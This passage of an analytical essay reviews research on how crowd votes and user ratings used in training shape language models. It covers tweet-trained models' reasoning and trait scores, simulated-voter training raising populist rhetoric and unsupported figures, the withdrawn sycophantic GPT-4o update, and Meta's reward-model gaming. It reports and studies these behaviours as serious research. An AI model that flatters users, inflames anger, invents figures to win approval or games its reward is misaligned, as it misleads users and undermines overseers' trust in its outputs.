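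It is harder to say whether other judges would be less harsh. The models in Russo and colleagues' study tended to excuse the poster where the crowd was evenly divided. But models differ widely. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three models the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters. Before any debate, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster and blamed someone else in 79–85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51–52% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

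Comparing the forum's verdicts with other people's judgments would be more informative, but none of these studies asked an independent sample to judge the same posts without seeing the forum's comments. The closest check comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had workers in India relabel ETHICS scenarios. The workers agreed with the original labels 93.9% of the time, but they judged only the short scenarios, not the ones labelled by votes.

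Blame may depend partly on how the story is told. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had stories retold from a different point of view, the models blamed only one side less often and more often found everybody or nobody at fault. The researchers didn't show the retellings to human readers, so it is unknown whether the crowd's verdicts would have shifted the same way.

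## Whether what voters reward reaches the trained model

The objection to training on votes also depends on its last premise, that the trained model reproduces what voters rewarded. Researchers have tested part of this by training one model on popular text and another on ignored text, or by letting an audience choose among a model's own messages. Both kinds of experiment found that audience approval can change a model. OpenAI also withdrew a version of ChatGPT's model after an update that gave users' ratings a larger role. There is much less evidence that trained models reproduce moral display in particular.

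### Short, popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four fully trained language models and continued pretraining them on tweets. One version of each model got tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Another got tweets with more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and each version was trained on its set three times. The team then trained every version on 5,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, because training on raw tweets damages a model's ability to follow instructions.

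The effects were largest in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The original model also received the 5,000 examples.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | Original model | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions, with step-by-step reasoning) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER (finding information in long texts) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
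| AdvBench (harmful requests; higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The personality scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes a situation and asks the model how it would act.

About half of the increase in Llama's psychopathy score appeared without any popular tweets. The score rose by 37.5 points after training on tweets that nobody had reacted to, and popular tweets added another 36. Mixtures of the two sets gave erratic results. The score was 29.4 with half of each, lower than with no popular tweets, and 74.1 with 80% popular tweets. The narcissism results are easier to interpret, because popular tweets raised the score above the original model's and ignored tweets lowered it below. The decline in reasoning is the most convincing result, because accuracy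 fell with each increase in the share of popular tweets.

The other three models, all from the Qwen family, changed much less. Their reasoning scores were 4 to 7 points lower after training on the popular tweets than after training on the ignored ones, compared with 15 for Llama. Their psychopathy scores were 0.8, 1.3 and 7.8 points higher. Qwen3 4B's psychopathy score fell from 21.5 in the original model to about 2 after the popular tweets and about 1 after the ignored ones. A developer therefore can't assume that other models' personality scores will change as Llama's did.

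### Popularity, length and anger

The two sets of tweets differed in length as well as popularity, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on sets chosen by popularity alone or by length alone. Choosing by popularity produced a gap of 16.6 points on the step-by-step science questions (54.1 against 70.7), compared with 10 points for length. Length mattered more for finding information in long texts and for harmful requests. Popularity and length were only weakly related in the tweets as a whole, so this is fairly good evidence that popular text can harm reasoning for reasons other than brevity.

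They published no personality scores for these separate sets, so the differences in narcissism and psychopathy could come from length, popularity or their combination.

The comparison with ignored tweets also exaggerates the effect of selection, because a developer who didn't select by popularity would use a more ordinary mixture, not long tweets that nobody liked. After training on the same amount of randomly chosen tweets, Llama scored 66.8 on the science questions and 76.4 on RULER. Training on short, popular tweets gave scores 9.6 and 5.4 points lower than these, whereas the gaps with ignored tweets were 14.9 and 18.7 points. Training on C4, a general web collection, also lowered the science score, from the original model's 77.2 to 66.6, so part of the drop after training on tweets comes from the extra training itself.

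Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on 5,000 tweets from each of the two main sets and found more anger, insults and negative sentiment in the short, popular ones. Singular first-person words such as "I" were also more common in that set. This fits the applause view, but the popular tweets' average anger score was only 0.016, against 0.003 in the other set, so most of them were not angry. The team treats these differences only as possible explanations for the personality scores.

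None of the tests measured moral display. Picking a callous action in a questionnaire doesn't involve condemning anyone, and someone who strongly condemns padded expenses usually claims to care about honesty. The results for harmful requests are slight evidence that Llama didn't become more moralistic. A more moralistic model might be expected to refuse more of them, but Llama complied more after training on popular tweets.

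The results are more relevant to careful judgement. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong answers by type of error. The model trained on short tweets selected without regard to popularity gave no reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for the one trained on tweets that were both short and popular. A model that leaves out reasoning in this way would probably also judge moral questions more often without weighing the other side. But the evidence comes from school science questions, and the researchers warn against assuming that text from Reddit, with its longer arguments and threaded discussions, would have the same effect.

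### Messages chosen by simulated voters

While Brain Rot tested what models learn from people's popular writing, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on their own most popular messages. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

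For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. The researchers then trained the model only on the message that the majority preferred. This resembles training on the higher-scored of two Reddit answers, except that the model wrote both messages. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on the messages.

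The election task comes closest to moral display. GPT-4o checked whether each statement used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and whether it contained figures that weren't in the candidate's biography. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote about standing up to the radical progressive left's assault on the Constitution. The gain in the table is the trained model's vote share against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

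| Model and training | Gain in votes | Populist language, before | Populist language, after | Unsupported figures, before | Unsupported figures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning messages | 2.4 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, winning messages and comments | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, winning messages | 4.2 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, winning messages and comments | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

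Populist language increased in all four cases, by between 1.4 and 3.3 percentage points. The abstract makes the results look more dramatic by reporting relative changes and combining different runs. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from a Llama run and the two increases come from a Qwen run, in which votes rose by only 2.4 points. In that Llama run, unsupported figures rose by 26.2% and populist language by 8.5%.

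In the other tasks, models that won more approval didn't always become less honest. When Qwen also learned from comments, the share of its social media posts with unsupported figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and its posts won 7.5 points more than an even share of likes. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the sales task, Llama gained about 6 points, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%.

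The simulated audience is a serious limitation for questions about voters. Some of its members were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and GPT-4o-mini may exaggerate what such characters would like. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Populist language increased again, by 19% on average in relative terms. Unsupported figures in campaign statements were no more or less common on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly.

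The study tested real people's reactions only for sales, so it did not check whether real voters preferred the more populist statements. Participants paid through an online platform preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products.

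The experiment also lacks a version trained on randomly chosen messages, so it does not show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from additional training on the model's own writing. Still, populist language rose with both models, both training methods and both audiences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment is the best evidence among these studies that selecting by approval can make a model's language more condemning, at least when the approval comes from simulated voters.

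### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published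 earlier that week, emphasised short-term feedback, which it said had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

An invented calculation shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the developer adds up two rewards,

total = a × (main reward) + b × (reward from ratings)

and a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward but one point higher on the ratings. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, the flattering answer trails by 0.4, and training discourages it. With a at 0.45 and b at 0.55, it leads by 0.1, and training encourages it. Users' tastes are the same in both cases. Only the weights have changed.

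OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each reward, or a comparison of the update with and without the user ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that a mixture of rewards containing user ratings can produce flattery on a large scale, but weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks also failed to stop the update. A small group of users tried it before its release and seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The user trials drew partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model. A developer who uses approval both to train and to test a model is unlikely to notice that it has become too eager to please.

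### Private ratings and public votes

A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up is normally rating an answer to their own question, while most people who vote on a Reddit answer didn't ask the question. The ChatGPT user also doesn't see earlier readers' scores or a ranked list of other answers, so private ratings avoid the distortions that come from voters copying earlier votes and from an answer's position on the page.

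But the user has a personal stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, and has already decided to do it, may give a thumbs-up to any answer that agrees. If they would rather keep quiet, they will probably give a thumbs-down to a reply that calls them an accomplice, even if a crowd would have liked it. On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, a verdict against the poster can rise to the top because onlookers approve of it.

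Private ratings may therefore train a model to flatter the person asking, while public votes may train it to condemn whoever the crowd dislikes. An angry denunciation of someone the user has quarrelled with combines flattery and moral display, and OpenAI's mention of fuelled anger suggests that the GPT-4o update may have produced some answers like this. When the user is at fault, the two signals are likely to favour opposite answers. The GPT-4o episode shows how approval can reach a model through a reward, but it doesn't establish that votes from onlookers would produce the same behaviour.

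### Predicted thumbs-up at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of ratings. Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explicitly to increase how much people used it. The main reward came from a model that learned from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also trained smaller models on users' behaviour to predict, for instance, whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

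Meta used these two predictions to help rank answers when choosing training examples. A model wrote several answers for each conversation, the reward models scored them, and the top-ranked answer became a training example if its score was high enough. Meta kept the predictions out of reinforcement learning, where the model could have learned to exploit their faults.

Nie and colleagues found several such faults. Users often left a clarifying question unrated, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. This puts careful judgement at a disadvantage. For example, such a predictor might mark down answer B in the expenses thread for asking how much money was involved. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the predictor could learn to reward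 flattery. Its score could also reflect a user's satisfaction with earlier answers instead of the quality of the latest one.

Even the reward from annotators caused problems when Meta relied on it too heavily. The reward model trained on users' conversations gave version 12's answers a 70.7% win rate over the previous version's, far above the usual range. In a live trial, the number of users hardly changed, and usage per user fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the model had learned to score higher on the reward model without pleasing people more, and afterwards aimed to keep the win rate below 65%.

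Meta also used a language model to judge whether answers were "preachy", meaning that they moralised or lectured, which is close to a measure of moral display. Over the 15 versions, the share of such answers fell from about 25% to under 18%, although most of the later versions increased use of the product. Optimising a model for its audience therefore doesn't have to make it more moralistic.

The decline can't be credited to the thumbs-up predictions, because Meta changed many other things between versions and regarded preachiness as a fault to monitor. The people in these conversations also differ from Reddit voters, because any lecture from the model would usually be aimed at them. They could dislike being lectured and still upvote a lecture aimed at somebody else.

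### Filters, selected answers and rewards

A pretraining filter is probably the weakest way for voters' preferences to reach a model. The earlier selection arithmetic shows that a modest link between votes and moral display changes the training text only modestly, and votes are only one of several influences on collections such as Dolma and DataComp-LM. Xing and colleagues tested a much stronger intervention. After their models had finished normal training, the team added a stage of pretraining on nothing but tweets, selected with extreme thresholds. Most of the damage disappeared when the team made each adjustment to the model ten times smaller.

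Later training can hide some of a filter's effect. Before training on the 5,000 instruction examples, the version of Llama trained on popular tweets scored 51 points lower on RULER than the version trained on ignored ones. Afterwards, the gap was 19 points. On the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, however, the gap grew from 5 points to 7. Even with 50,000 instruction examples, the model scored 17 points below the original on the science questions with step-by-step reasoning. Those are losses of ability, and a moralising tone may be easier to remove because post-training directly trains how a model answers.

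Training on selected answers has a more direct effect, since every example is a response for the model to imitate. In one round, though, the model only imitates answers that it or a similar model could already write. That may be why populist language in El and Zou's experiment rose by only a few points. Repeating this with each new version, as Meta does, could add up to a larger change.

Votes affect the trained model most directly when they are used as a reward, because the reward can push the model towards answers more extreme than any that voters have seen. How strongly it does so depends on how much weight the developer gives the votes and what else is in the reward. Votes used in Anthropic's preference model pretraining affect the reward less directly, because later training on paid comparisons can correct what the preference model learned from them.

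A faulty reward is also easier to undo. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days, whereas a developer who found a fault in a pretraining filter might have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. This ranking of the routes is inferred mainly from how each method works. None of these teams used the same votes to filter data, select answers and set a reward, and then compared the resulting models.

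None of them varied only the use of votes and then measured moralising or moral reasoning in a model's answers. Such an experiment needn't take much computing time. El and Zou report that all their training and related tests took about 75 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, excluding the simulated audiences and automatic checks. Researchers could adapt their design to compare models trained on top-scored moral answers with models trained on randomly chosen ones, as proposed earlier.
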